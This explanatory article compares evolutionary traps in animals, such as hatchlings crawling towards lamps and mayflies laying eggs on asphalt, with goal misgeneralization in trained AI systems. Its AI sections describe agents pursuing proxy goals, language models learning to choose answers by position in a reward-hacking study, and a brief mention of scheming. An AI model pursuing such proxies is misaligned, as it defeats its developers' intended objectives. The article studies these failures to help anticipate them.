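# Evolutionary traps and what they show about predicting learned preferences when new options appear

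## What is an evolutionary trap, and why does it matter for AI?

An evolutionary trap occurs when an animal chooses something that harms it because it follows a signal that used to lead to something good. Biologists have described such traps in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, mostly where people changed the surroundings faster than the animals could adapt. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a related worry that a system that behaved well throughout training may competently pursue the wrong thing in a new situation. Researchers in both fields want to know how well they can predict an animal's or a system's preferences when it meets new options.

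Sea turtle hatchlings are the standard example. They dig themselves out of the sand at night and have to reach the water before they dry out or a predator finds them. *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* (Witherington, 2022) describes experiments in which hatchlings crawl towards the middle of the brightest horizon, where the light is low and spread over a broad span. On a natural beach that direction is the sea, since dunes and plants darken the landward side. A full moon over the land does not lead them astray, despite the popular belief that they follow the moon, because it is too high and its light brightens every direction. A street lamp looks bright because it is close, but it leaves the rest of the night dark, so the land becomes the brightest direction and the hatchlings crawl inland.

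How often this happens depends heavily on the beach. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,048 nests on a built-up stretch of Florida's Gulf coast from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36%), at least five hatchlings left tracks that strayed from the path to the sea, whereas the statewide figure for 2018 was 3%. About 39% of the stray hatchlings in Pinellas reached the water anyway. Researchers generally presume the rest died, but tides and foot traffic wipe out tracks, so the true share that reached it is probably higher. Hatchlings went astray more often on nights with little moon, as one would expect if the problem is how much the lamps stand out.

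Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016) ran a controlled test in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*. They tagged 40 green turtle hatchlings on a remote Australian beach and released half of them into the sea while a 400-watt lamp shone from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it.

The bright, low horizon is a cue, which is a feature that an animal can perceive and uses to judge an option whose true value it cannot observe. A hatchling can see brightness but not whether it will survive if it crawls in a given direction. The true value is fitness, the animal's expected contribution to later generations, which biologists in practice measure by survival or number of young. Preference is the likelihood that an animal chooses an option when other options it can detect are equally available. In this sense, a hatchling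 that crawls to a lamp with the sea in plain view prefers the lamp, regardless of what it feels, if anything.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, gave the phenomenon its general name, "evolutionary trap". Ecologists already used the term "ecological trap" for cases where an animal settled in a poor habitat because of cues that had once gone with good habitat. The paper pointed out that the same thing can go wrong in any decision that rests on cues, including when to breed, whom to mate with and what to eat. It defines an evolutionary trap as one that arises when a sudden human change to the environment breaks the link between a cue and the outcome that normally followed from it. Ecological traps are the subset in which the animal is choosing a habitat. The hatchlings' trap is evolutionary but not, strictly, ecological, because they are choosing a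 direction rather than a habitat.

Noonan's *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the usual explanation for why animals rely on such simple rules. Selection makes a decision rule only as complex as normal conditions require, and an animal with a rule that covered every contingency would risk reacting to noise. There were no lamps behind the beach while the turtles' rule was evolving, so there was no selection against crawling towards them.

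### Three ways a trap forms

*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways the cues that attract animals to a habitat can stop matching its quality. The habitat can become more attractive without getting better, it can get worse while looking the same, or a single change can make it both more attractive and worse.

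They illustrate this with an animal that judges habitat by the density of shrubs. In this version of the example, the animal is a bird and the numbers are invented. Habitat X has sparse shrubs, an attractiveness of 3, and supports one chick per pair each year. Habitat Y has thick shrubs, an attractiveness of 6, and supports three. We assume that each habitat has room for every pair and that the birds split evenly when two habitats look alike. Every pair settles in Y and raises three chicks a year, so judging by shrub density leads the birds to the better habitat.

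Now a restoration programme plants shrubs in X until it looks just like Y, without improving anything else the birds need. Half the pairs settle in each habitat, and the average falls to two chicks. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap, in which the animals choose the worse option as readily as the better one. If the programme plants so many shrubs that X's attractiveness rises to 9, every pair settles in X and the average falls to one. This is a severe trap, in which the animals prefer the worse option even though the better one is still available. X now acts as a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

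Robertson and Hutto illustrate the other two routes with an insect-eating bird that looks for fresh green leaves. In one, foresters spray part of a good habitat, which kills the insects but doesn't change how the leaves look. In the other, the spray also makes the leaves glisten, so the ruined part looks better to the bird than the intact part.

| Change | Altered habitat: attractiveness / chicks per pair | Alternative: attractiveness / chicks per pair | Where pairs settle | Average chicks per pair |
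|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 1 | 6 / 3 | All in the alternative | 3 |
| Planting matches normal shrub density | 6 / 1 | 6 / 3 | Half in each | 2 (equal-preference trap) |
| Planting overshoots | 9 / 1 | 6 / 3 | All in the altered habitat | 1 (severe trap) |
| Spraying kills insects, leaves look the same | 6 / 1 | 6 / 3 | Half in each | 2 (equal-preference trap) |
| Spraying kills insects, leaves glisten | 9 / 1 | 6 / 3 | All in the altered habitat | 1 (severe trap) |

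A bird that picked its habitat by tossing a coin would average two chicks. In an equal-preference trap, the evolved rule does no better than that, so the cue has become useless. In a severe trap, the rule averages one chick, so the bird would do better choosing at random.

A fall in quality can also produce a severe trap without any change in the cue. Suppose the foresters spray the whole of Y and its yield drops from three chicks to none. Y still has an attractiveness of 6, compared with 3 for X, so every pair keeps settling in Y and raises no chicks, although each could have raised one in X.

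The turtles fit the route in which only attractiveness changes. Crawling inland was always bad for hatchlings, but it became attractive to them because of the lamps.

Most of the striking cases follow sudden change, but Robertson and Hutto do not require the change to be sudden. A trap that covers only a small part of a species' range may harm the population too little for selection to remove the preference, so the trap can persist for a long time. Robertson and Hutto also stress that traps concern the behaviour of individuals, so a population may contain trapped animals without shrinking.

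### What it takes to demonstrate one

Robertson and Hutto ask for three pieces of evidence to show that an evolutionary trap exists. First, the animals must prefer one option or, for an equal-preference trap, choose both equally. Second, a reasonable stand-in for fitness must differ between the options. Third, animals that take the preferred option, or the equally preferred one, must do worse than animals that take another available option.

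Preference is where most studies fall short. Many infer it from where animals are most numerous, but a crowd in a poor habitat may consist of weaker animals that stronger ones have driven out of a good one. Robertson and Hutto accept other signs:

- which habitat arriving migrants fill first
- where the dominant individuals live
- which territories their owners keep from year to year
- where numbers stay stable while they swing elsewhere
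- what animals pick in a choice experiment

Studies that count predator raids on artificial nests cannot qualify, because no bird chose the site. Only five of the 45 papers that Robertson and Hutto reviewed met all three criteria. Fitness is also hard to measure, because a choice that leaves an animal with fewer young this year may leave it with more over its lifetime.

The lamp experiment is good evidence of the hatchlings' preference. The evidence on fitness is less direct, because the Pinellas team mostly inferred deaths from tracks that never reached the water. Still, few biologists doubt the direction of the effect. *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*, a page from Florida's wildlife commission (FWC), attributes thousands of hatchling deaths a year in the state to artificial lighting. Robertson and Blumstein include lamplit beaches in their table of traps in *How to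 disarm an evolutionary trap* (2019). They also note that adult females avoid lit beaches when they come ashore to lay, even though the same lights attract hatchlings.

A trap is also narrower than an evolutionary mismatch. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) defines mismatch as the harm that results when a trait that evolved in one environment ends up in another. The trait need not involve a choice or ever have been useful. For example, birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, which is disastrous once mammalian predators arrive. Losing the fear may have freed the birds for other activities, or mutations may have accumulated with nothing to remove them. It is a mismatch under either explanation, but it is a trap only if a cue that once served the birds well now leads them to the harmful option.

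Definitions of an evolutionary trap differ. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* also includes the opposite error, in which animals avoid something that would benefit them. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, treat that as a separate error, neglecting an "undervalued resource", and place both errors within mismatch theory.

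### The question for AI

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The system is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm shifts the numbers a little towards whatever would have scored better. This repeats an enormous number of times. The developers choose the scoring to match their intended objective. The resulting system has a trained objective, which is whatever its choices tend to bring about. The term does not imply that the system wants anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly define a system's goals by what its behaviour achieves, without requiring that it represent a goal internally.

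The trained and intended objectives can differ without anyone noticing, because both may call for the same behaviour in every training situation. They can call for different behaviour under distribution shift, when the situations after training differ from those in training. One kind of shift is a change in the option set, which is all the actions or objects a chooser can reach at a given time. For example, a system that learned to answer questions and then gains the ability to send emails has options that it got no feedback on in training.

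The result can be goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that produced good behaviour in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Shah and colleagues found a more telling example. They took an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot just as skilfully, steering round obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, even though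 its observations included its reward. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and does much less damage to the score. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 here, while one that follows the anti-expert scores well below zero. Like the bird in a severe trap, the agent did worse than chance because it was good at following its rule.

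Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose correct answer was at position A. Every training example was factually correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position.

The scoring was not at fault in any of these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. Traps look more like misgeneralization, since the hatchlings' ancestors did survive by crawling towards the bright horizon.

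*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger with two numbers. A situation is distinguishing if pursuing the true goal and pursuing a proxy goal require different behaviour. The share of distinguishing situations is α in training and β after deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. When α is close to 0, training almost never penalises the proxy, so a system may well learn it. When β is close to 1, the proxy fails in almost every situation the system meets after deployment. This description also fits fairly well when sea turtle hatchlings crawl toward the brightest low horizon to reach the sea. Before electric light, that horizon was hardly ever inland (α near 0), but on a brightly lit shore it often is.

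Set side by side, the proposed correspondence looks like this:

| Biology | Sea turtles | AI training | Sphere-visiting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Hatchlings that reached the sea left descendants | Training | Adjustments towards higher reward |
| Fitness | Survival and later reproduction | Intended objective | Visiting spheres in the correct order |
| Cue | Broad, low, bright horizon | Rewarded feature | The partner bot's path |
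| New habitat | Lamplit beach | New option | Following an anti-expert |

People dispute whether the rows match, partly because selection acts on genes over many generations while training adjusts a single system directly. Most of the argument so far has been about humans. *Scheming AIs* (2023) mentions the familiar version, in which evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but they ended up pursuing proxies such as pleasure and status, sometimes using condoms to do so. It leaves open whether this is an example of goal misgeneralization, an analogy for it, or neither.

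## Which traps are documented, and how strong is the evidence?

Battin's 2004 review *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* described the evidence for ecological traps as largely anecdotal. In 2006 Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers whose authors claimed to have found a trap, or which other authors had cited as evidence of one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. In another 18, the evidence for preference was the number of animals, nests or territories in each habitat. One example is manatees, which crowd into the warm outflow of power stations in severe winters and may die when the warm water stops.

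Five of the eight papers also met the two criteria about fitness. Goldeneyes, a kind of duck, show why these criteria matter. The females preferred to nest near the shore and the forest edge, but researchers could not detect any loss of fitness from doing so. Robertson and Hutto rated the evidence as strong in only three of the five papers, because the other two compared a single plot of one habitat with a single plot of another. Any other difference between the plots could explain the result. Many of the 45 studies had other purposes, so the audit is better evidence of how people cite them than of the quality of the fieldwork.

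By 2019 there was more evidence. Robertson and Blumstein gathered 594 papers by searching for the terms "ecological trap" and "evolutionary trap" and by following citations to and from three central papers. They kept the 43 papers, covering 100 species, that had evidence on both preference and fitness. Their examples include African wild dogs near park borders, where hunters kill more of them, and red-necked grebes, waterbirds that settle at commercial fish ponds where the fish are too big for their chicks to eat.

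The 594 papers include any that cite the central three, whether or not they tested for a trap, so 43 out of 594 is not a 7% success rate. The 43 also leave out good studies, because Robertson and Blumstein only counted species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had assessed, and the IUCN has not assessed most insects.

Hale and Swearer found in their review *Ecological traps* (2016) that most studies had looked at behaviour in only a few habitat patches close together. The literature therefore has much more evidence about what individual animals choose than about how those choices affect whole populations.

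### The best-supported cases

Adult mayflies have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by heading for horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Flat water polarizes the light it reflects in this way, and field experiments by Kriska and colleagues in 1998 showed that some asphalt does too. Robertson and Hutto explain that a road polarizes light so evenly that it can attract mayflies much more strongly than a pond or stream does. The mayflies lay their eggs on the road, and all the eggs die.

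This is about as clear as a severe trap can be. The experiments tested the choice directly, and the wrong choice leaves the eggs no chance of hatching. Kriska's study was also one of only two among the 45 that assigned treatments at random.

The other was a study of dragonflies and damselflies by Horváth and colleagues, also from 1998. The destruction of oil pipelines in the Gulf War had left lakes of crude oil, which reflect strongly polarized light. In choice experiments, the insects preferred crude and waste oil even when suitable water was close by. Those that landed on the oil got stuck and died. Researchers have since found that cars and gravestones also attract water-seeking insects, and that some lay their eggs on solar panels. These objects have little in common except how they reflect light, so that is the most likely explanation for the behaviour.

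The evidence on indigo buntings, a North American songbird, takes more interpretation. Buntings like forest edges, and they used to depend on natural disturbance to create the young, scrubby habitat they breed in. Weldon and Haddad (2005) studied them in openings cut into forest for the experiment, some of which had convoluted outlines and therefore far more edge. The openings with more edge attracted older males, which were also more likely to return the following year. Both are signs of preference. Yet buntings raised fewer young in those openings, and fewer the closer they nested to an edge, presumably because edges also attract nest predators.

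Nobody watched a bunting choose between two openings, and Robertson and Hutto warn that field signs of preference like these can mislead when taken one at a time. Here two signs were consistent, and the researchers had created several copies of the habitats, which rules out many other explanations.

The two weaker papers are about birds in introduced vegetation. Blackcaps arriving in spring settled in a plantation of black locust, an exotic tree, before natural floodplain forest, but predators took more of their nests in the plantation. Chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland songbird, arrived in native and exotic grassland at about the same time, so they seemed to prefer neither. In the exotic grassland they lost more nests, and their chicks grew more slowly and weighed less when they left the nest.

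Some later studies isolated the cause better. *Impacts of human-induced environmental change in wetlands on aquatic animals* (Sievers, Hale and colleagues) describes a study by Hawlena and colleagues (2010) of a critically endangered desert lizard that was declining where people had planted trees. Hawlena and colleagues suspected that the trees gave predatory birds perches, which were rare in the lizards' natural habitat. To test this, they put up metal poles, which provided perches but nothing else that a tree does, and the birds killed more lizards. Lizards on the move showed no preference for either habitat, which makes this an equal-preference trap. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the trap wiped out one of the species' last two populations.

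Butterflies preferred a restored wetland to a natural site, even though their eggs survived about one-seventh as often in the restored wetland. The restoration had added the plant on which they lay their eggs, but the wetland flooded every year, while the natural site stayed dry. In the natural site, tall exotic grasses had grown up around the plants and made them harder to see.

People also build traps on purpose. Swearer, Morris and colleagues, in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, point out that octopus fishing meets the criteria for a trap. Octopuses like to shelter in holes, so fishers put out pots of the right size and haul them up with the octopuses inside. A Roman mosaic in Tunis suggests that fishers were doing this by the third century. They can count on an octopus to accept an object that none of its ancestors had encountered if it looks enough like a hole.

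### The beetle and the beer bottle

The best-known trap is the beer bottle that male beetles try to mate with, though people have embellished the story in retelling it. In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects along dirt roads in Western Australia when they found a male giant jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded "stubby", a short, golden-brown beer bottle. Two other stubbies nearby also had males on them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes the test that followed. The biologists stood four stubbies in the open, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the biologists removed it. One male continued while ants were biting him.

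Male jewel beetles tried to mate with brown beer bottles that resembled females. Female jewel beetles are bigger than the males, shiny brown and covered in dimples. The bottles were the same brown and had a band of small glass bumps near the base that caught the light in much the same way. They had long since dried out, so the beer wasn't the attraction. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne explained that males have evolved to prefer the largest brown female they can find, because larger females carry more eggs. A beer bottle fits that preference exceptionally well. Rentz's own account, Bunyipco's *Beetles on Bottle* (2011), adds that he and Gwynne also tried bottles of other colours, sizes and shapes, which attracted no beetles.

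This is good evidence that the stubby triggered the males' mating behaviour and fair evidence about which features did so. It is weaker evidence that they preferred bottles to females. Robertson and Blumstein write that males ignored fertile females nearby, but the experiment, as Gwynne and Rentz describe it, offered males a bottle or no bottle, with no live female for comparison. Ants pulled males off the bottles and dismembered them, but the effect on the species is unclear. Gwynne said only that females were "probably losing mates".

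According to KUNC, beer companies removed the bumps from their bottles after learning that the bottles were harming the beetle population, and beetle life then returned to normal. Robertson and Blumstein also say the new bottle eliminated the trap, but they don't say why the manufacturer changed it.

Gwynne and Rentz, who discovered the trap, are much less sure. They told Live Science that Gwynne had written to the brewing company and never got an answer. Later bottles did lack the bumps. Gwynne knew of a television programme that credited their research for the change, but he had not been able to verify the claim. In his blog post, Rentz suggests only that the smoother bottles, together with a deposit that gave people a reason to return them, may have helped. He considers land clearing for farming and mining a far worse threat to the beetles.

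Nobody has established why the bumps were removed from the bottles. Smooth bottles probably attract fewer males, judging by the results for the other bottles in the original trials. Neither Gwynne nor Rentz reports beetle counts that would show a recovery.

### Harm without a preference for it

*Evolution of the polycrisis*, a paper on traps that humanity may have set for itself, gives insects that gather at artificial lights and seabirds that eat plastic as key examples from other species. Both behaviours are real and can kill the animals, but biologists dispute whether the animals are following a cue towards an option they prefer.

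Savoca and colleagues proposed in 2016 that plastic at sea smells like food, which they called an "olfactory trap". Many petrels and their relatives hunt by smell, and some of them respond to dimethyl sulfide, a gas that spreads when small animals graze on floating algae and so tends to mark places with food. The researchers left plastic beads in the ocean off California for a few weeks, and the beads began to give off the gas. They then compared published records across species and found that birds that respond to the gas tended to swallow plastic more often.

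In a comment published the following year, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues accepted that plastic can pick up the smell but objected to the comparison between species. They argued that Savoca's team had relied on questionable data, misclassified some of the birds and neglected other traits that might explain why some species swallow more plastic than others. Savoca and colleagues replied and stood by their conclusion.

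The chemistry seems sound, but the evidence that the smell leads birds to swallow plastic is weak. The 2016 study did not offer birds plastic with and without the smell to see which they took. A petrel might instead pick up plastic because of how it looks, or swallow a fish that had already eaten some. The harm could be the same whether the bird was attracted by the smell, attracted by the look, or ate a contaminated fish, but only the first two involve a preference for plastic.

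Insects at lamps are an even better warning, because the attraction looks so obvious. Fabian and colleagues (2024) filmed them with high-speed cameras, in the laboratory and in the field, and reconstructed their flight in three dimensions. Most of the insects tilted their backs towards the lamp and flew across the direction of the light, which often made them circle the lamp. If they had been heading for it, they should have steered towards it.

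A flying insect needs to know which way is up, and for as long as insects have flown, the sky has been brighter than the ground, even at night. An insect that keeps its back to the brightest region therefore stays level, but near a lamp the same reflex rolls it sideways and keeps it turning. In recordings of insects flying close to lamps, those that passed over a light shining upwards often flipped onto their backs and fell. Not all species reacted this way, and oleander hawkmoths flew past without much trouble. The recordings don't show what brings insects in from further away.

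If this is right, the insect is following a cue that used to be reliable, as in a trap, but it uses the cue to control its body rather than to choose where to go. It may reach the lamp without having preferred it to anything else. If insects wanted to reach the light, it should matter little which way the lamp points as long as they can see it. If they are trying to stay upright, a lamp below them should disrupt their flight much more than a diffuse glow overhead, and Fabian's team found that it did.

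Turtle hatchlings seem to be the more straightforward case, since most of their tracks in the moored-boat experiment led towards the lamp. The insects are more like the sphere-visiting agent that could no longer steer after Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

Some lists of traps do not clearly separate mistaken preferences from failures to detect a danger. Robertson and Blumstein, for example, list failure to detect a dangerous man-made object as a sign of what they call "navigational traps". If a bat flies into a wall it has not detected, the collision is not evidence that it prefers walls.

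### The missing denominator

To predict what animals will do with new options, we need to know how often those options turn out to be traps. Even a long list of traps can't show this, because it leaves out the new options that animals used safely or sensibly avoided. There are many of these, and Greggor et al. note that some animals respond well to new circumstances straight away.

The evidence is mixed for songbirds that nest in introduced plants. Stinson and Pejchar (2017), in *The effects of introduced plants on songbird reproductive success*, gathered 133 results from 32 articles. The birds did worse with the introduced plants in 35% of the results, better in 31%, and about the same in the rest. Only 20 of these differences were statistically significant, and 15 of those were harmful. Cardinals that nested in exotic honeysuckle, for example, raised 20% fewer young over the season, whereas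 grey catbirds may benefit from invasive shrubs because the dense cover hides their large nests.

Eighteen of the articles considered whether the plants were traps, and seven (39%) found some support for it. The abstract gives the total as 16, but seven is 39% of 18. Stinson and Pejchar mostly relied on the original authors' judgment of what counted as a trap, and they suggest the true share may be lower.

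Swearer and colleagues came closer to measuring how often traps occur among the cases tested. They searched for studies of how marine animals respond to human changes of any kind, including piers, pollution, fishing and marine reserves, and found 518. Only 18 combined an experimental test of preference with a direct measure of survival or reproduction. In five of these, fitness did not clearly differ between habitats. Of the other 13, six were consistent with a trap, and in seven the animals preferred the better habitat.

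Evidence from individual marine cases is similarly mixed. Researchers tested coastal fish farms and offshore wind farms and found no evidence that they act as traps. But Swearer and Hale's *When good animals make bad decisions* (2017) reports that southern hulafish, a small reef fish, were three times as likely to settle on artificial reefs as on natural ones, and nine times as likely to die there. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports only a potential trap, in which young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species already live there.

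Sievers and colleagues reviewed 271 wetland studies. Only four had usable data on preference, and only one, on the butterfly in the restored wetland, could test for a trap. They also found that animals in altered wetlands often survived or bred less well than those in natural ones, even though they were about as numerous.

| Literature reviewed | Studies | Able to test for a trap, or addressed the question | Found one |
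|---|---|---|---|
| Papers claimed or cited as showing an ecological trap | 45 | 8 measured preference acceptably | 5 |
| Songbirds nesting in introduced plants | 32 | 18 | 7, mostly by the authors' own judgement |
| Marine animals and human change | 518 | 18 | 6 |
| Animals in altered wetlands | 271 | 1 | 1 |

Across the songbirds and the 13 marine studies combined, about four in ten new options were traps. That share is not a reliable estimate for new options in general, because biologists tend to study places where animals are dying or where they suspect that something is wrong. Measuring both preference and fitness also takes so much work that few would do it without a specific reason.

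An invented example shows how far this could distort the figure. Suppose that animals meet 1,000 new options, of which 50 are traps, so the true rate is 5%. Biologists study half of the traps, because dead animals attract attention, but only 4% of the 950 harmless options. They would then study 25 traps and 38 harmless options, and about 40% of the published studies would report a trap, even if every study were flawless.

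The choice of species is skewed too. According to Swearer and colleagues, most research on ecological traps covers land animals, especially birds in Europe and North America. Of the species in Robertson and Blumstein's 43 papers, 53% are threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds and 20% of all mammals. Traps may be pushing those species towards extinction. But biologists also study rare species more, as Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge, so they would find more traps among them even if traps were equally common in other species.

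Low statistical power adds to the problem. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* examined 87 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) from across ecology and evolutionary biology. The typical study had only about a 15% chance of detecting a real effect. Studies with so little power tend to reach significance only when chance has inflated the result, and by the paper's estimate the field overstates its effects about fourfold. In around 8% of cases, the reported effect would point in the wrong direction. These figures are not specific to traps. They cast little doubt on a finding like the mayflies', where every egg dies, but more on a modest difference in nesting success between two kinds of grass.

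Other biases make traps look rarer than they are. Robertson and Blumstein think biologists miss traps because they often don't know which cues an animal uses and sometimes can't perceive them. For example, people can't see the polarization of light without instruments, so a casual observer wouldn't notice that a road might look like a river to an animal that can. Because there were so few solid cases, Robertson and Hutto concluded that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

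To estimate how often new options become traps, researchers would have to sample the new options that a group of animals meets, without selecting them by outcome, and then measure preference and fitness for each one. None of these reviews had such a sample.

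## How does a preference extend to options never met before?

The ancestors of today's mayflies met ponds, streams and dry ground, but never asphalt, and those that laid their eggs in water left descendants. Selection could favour the right response to anything from dry ground to the shiniest pond, but it had nothing to act on outside that range. A mayfly's response to a road is a side effect of the eyes and nerves that produce its response to ponds.

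Biologists describe this with a reaction norm, a curve that shows how strongly an animal responds at each value of a cue. For insects that breed in water, the cue is the percentage of reflected light that is horizontally polarized. This percentage is below about 30% for most land and roughly 30% to 80% for natural water, but it can reach 95% to 100% for asphalt, glass and solar panels. The table shows three invented reaction norms, with responses on a scale from 0 to 100.

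| Rule | 16% (land) | 51% (water) | 75% (dark, smooth water) | 99% (asphalt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 5 | 50 | 75 | 99 |
| Levels off | 5 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Turns down | 5 | 50 | 75 | 10 |

Before there were roads, insects with these three rules would have made the same choices all their lives, so selection could not have favored one rule over another. At a road, the first insect falls into a severe trap, the second falls into an equal-preference trap, and the third flies on to the pond. Each has a hidden preference, which is a preference, left undetermined by selection or training, for a stimulus never met in the past.

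### Flies at five levels of polarization

Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, measured real curves of this kind. They put salad oil in trays painted white, black or one of three greys, and set the trays on lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. Darker trays polarized the light they reflected more strongly, from about 16% for white through 28%, 51% and 87% for the greys to 98% to 100% for black. The 28% and 51% trays were typical of natural water, while the two darkest polarized light more strongly than water can.

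Each site had three rows of trays, at 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank, with one tray of each shade in every row. On three evenings in May and June 2012, the team trapped insects for two hours around sunset and moved the trays around every 20 minutes so that position couldn't explain the catch. They caught 6,720 adult aquatic flies from 12 families, seven of which were common enough to analyse.

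The more strongly polarizing trays caught more insects from all seven families, and every family was most attracted to degrees of polarization above the natural range. With the families weighted equally, the 51% tray caught more than the two paler ones, the 87% tray caught more than the 51% tray, and the black tray caught the most. Non-biting midges made up 2,790 of the insects caught, and their numbers rose faster at higher degrees of polarization.

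But 10 metres from the water, two families, the biting midges and the long-legged flies, were less common in the black trays than in the dark grey ones. At 5 and 50 metres, their catches rose with polarization. Robertson and colleagues note that flies that had evolved to avoid artificial surfaces would show such a dip. They doubt this explanation because the dip should then appear at every distance and in places with many artificial surfaces, and these sites were rural. The dip may be partly chance, because the evidence for it is much weaker than for the overall rise. Still, extending each family's curve in a straight line would have given the right direction in general but the wrong prediction for these two families in the black trays, at least at 10 metres.

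The experiment has some limits as a measure of hidden preferences. The team placed each row of trays on black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, to attract insects, so the flies they counted may have been the ones most inclined to approach strong polarization. No tray had a degree of polarization between 51% and 87%, so the experiment did not compare an artificial surface with the most strongly polarizing natural water. The curves of several families also changed with distance from the river (the non-biting midges' curve was steepest at 10 metres), so a reaction norm measured in one place may not hold in another.

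### Supernormal stimuli and peak shift

Ethologists (biologists who study animal behaviour) had described supernormal stimuli for other animals long before anyone measured flies on oil. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the field, showed male grayling butterflies paper females in different shades of grey and found in 1942 that males chased darker dummies more often. Ghirlanda and Enquist collect other cases in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*. Ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white. Herring gulls chose the lighter of two grey eggs, although they did not reliably prefer a pure white egg to darker ones.

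Psychologists found something similar in learned behaviour and called it peak shift. In 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) but not at a second light with a slightly longer wavelength. When he then tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550 nm, on the side away from the unrewarded light. The peak moved further when the two training lights had been closer together.

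The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward at one wavelength creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar wavelengths, and lack of reward at another creates a tendency to hold back that spreads the same way. The strength of the animal's response is the first tendency minus the second. In the invented example below, both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 nm. The tendency to respond peaks at 100 at the rewarded 550 nm, and the tendency to hold back peaks at 60 at the unrewarded 570 nm.

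| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 540 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 560 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 570 (unrewarded) | 61 | 60 | 1 |

The pigeon responds more strongly at 540 nm, which it has never seen, than at 550 nm, which has always brought food, and its response peaks at about 543 nm. Moving from 550 to 540 nm lowers the tendency to respond by 12 points, but it lowers the tendency to hold back by 17. If the unrewarded light is at 590 nm instead, the curves for these two tendencies barely overlap, and the peak moves back to about 547 nm.

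Spence's account predicts a modest shift followed by a decline, and *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli. Spence's account can't explain a response that keeps rising, as it did in Tinbergen's butterflies, because it treats the response as the difference between two bell curves, which eventually falls to zero.

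Ghirlanda and Enquist get both patterns from a different starting point, the animal's sense organs. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell. To find how much two stimuli overlap, they multiply the activations cell by cell and add up the results:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose an animal has come to respond to one stimulus, s⁺, and to ignore another, s⁻. Its response to a new stimulus s then increases with s·s⁺ − s·s⁻. For example, in an eye with two cells, the ignored light might activate each cell to 0.3 and the good one to 0.6. The formula gives 0.18 for the ignored light and 0.36 for the good one. A brighter light that the animal has never met, which activates each cell to 0.9, scores 0.54. The score keeps rising with brightness until the cells can't respond any more strongly.

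Unlike a change of brightness, a change of colour activates some cells more and others less, while the total stays about the same. The pattern of activation therefore overlaps less with that of the familiar colour as the new colour gets further from it, so the response has a peak. Degree of polarization probably behaves more like brightness than colour, which would explain why most of the flies' curves kept rising.

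Whether responses increase toward higher or lower values depends on what the animal learned to ignore. In a 1975 experiment, Huff and colleagues trained one group of rats to respond to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and another group to do the reverse. The first group responded more to louder noises and the second to quieter ones. Pigeons that learned to respond to a tone but not to silence responded most to the tone itself. Predicting how a preference will extend therefore requires knowing both which option the animal likes and which alternatives it learned, or evolved, to reject.

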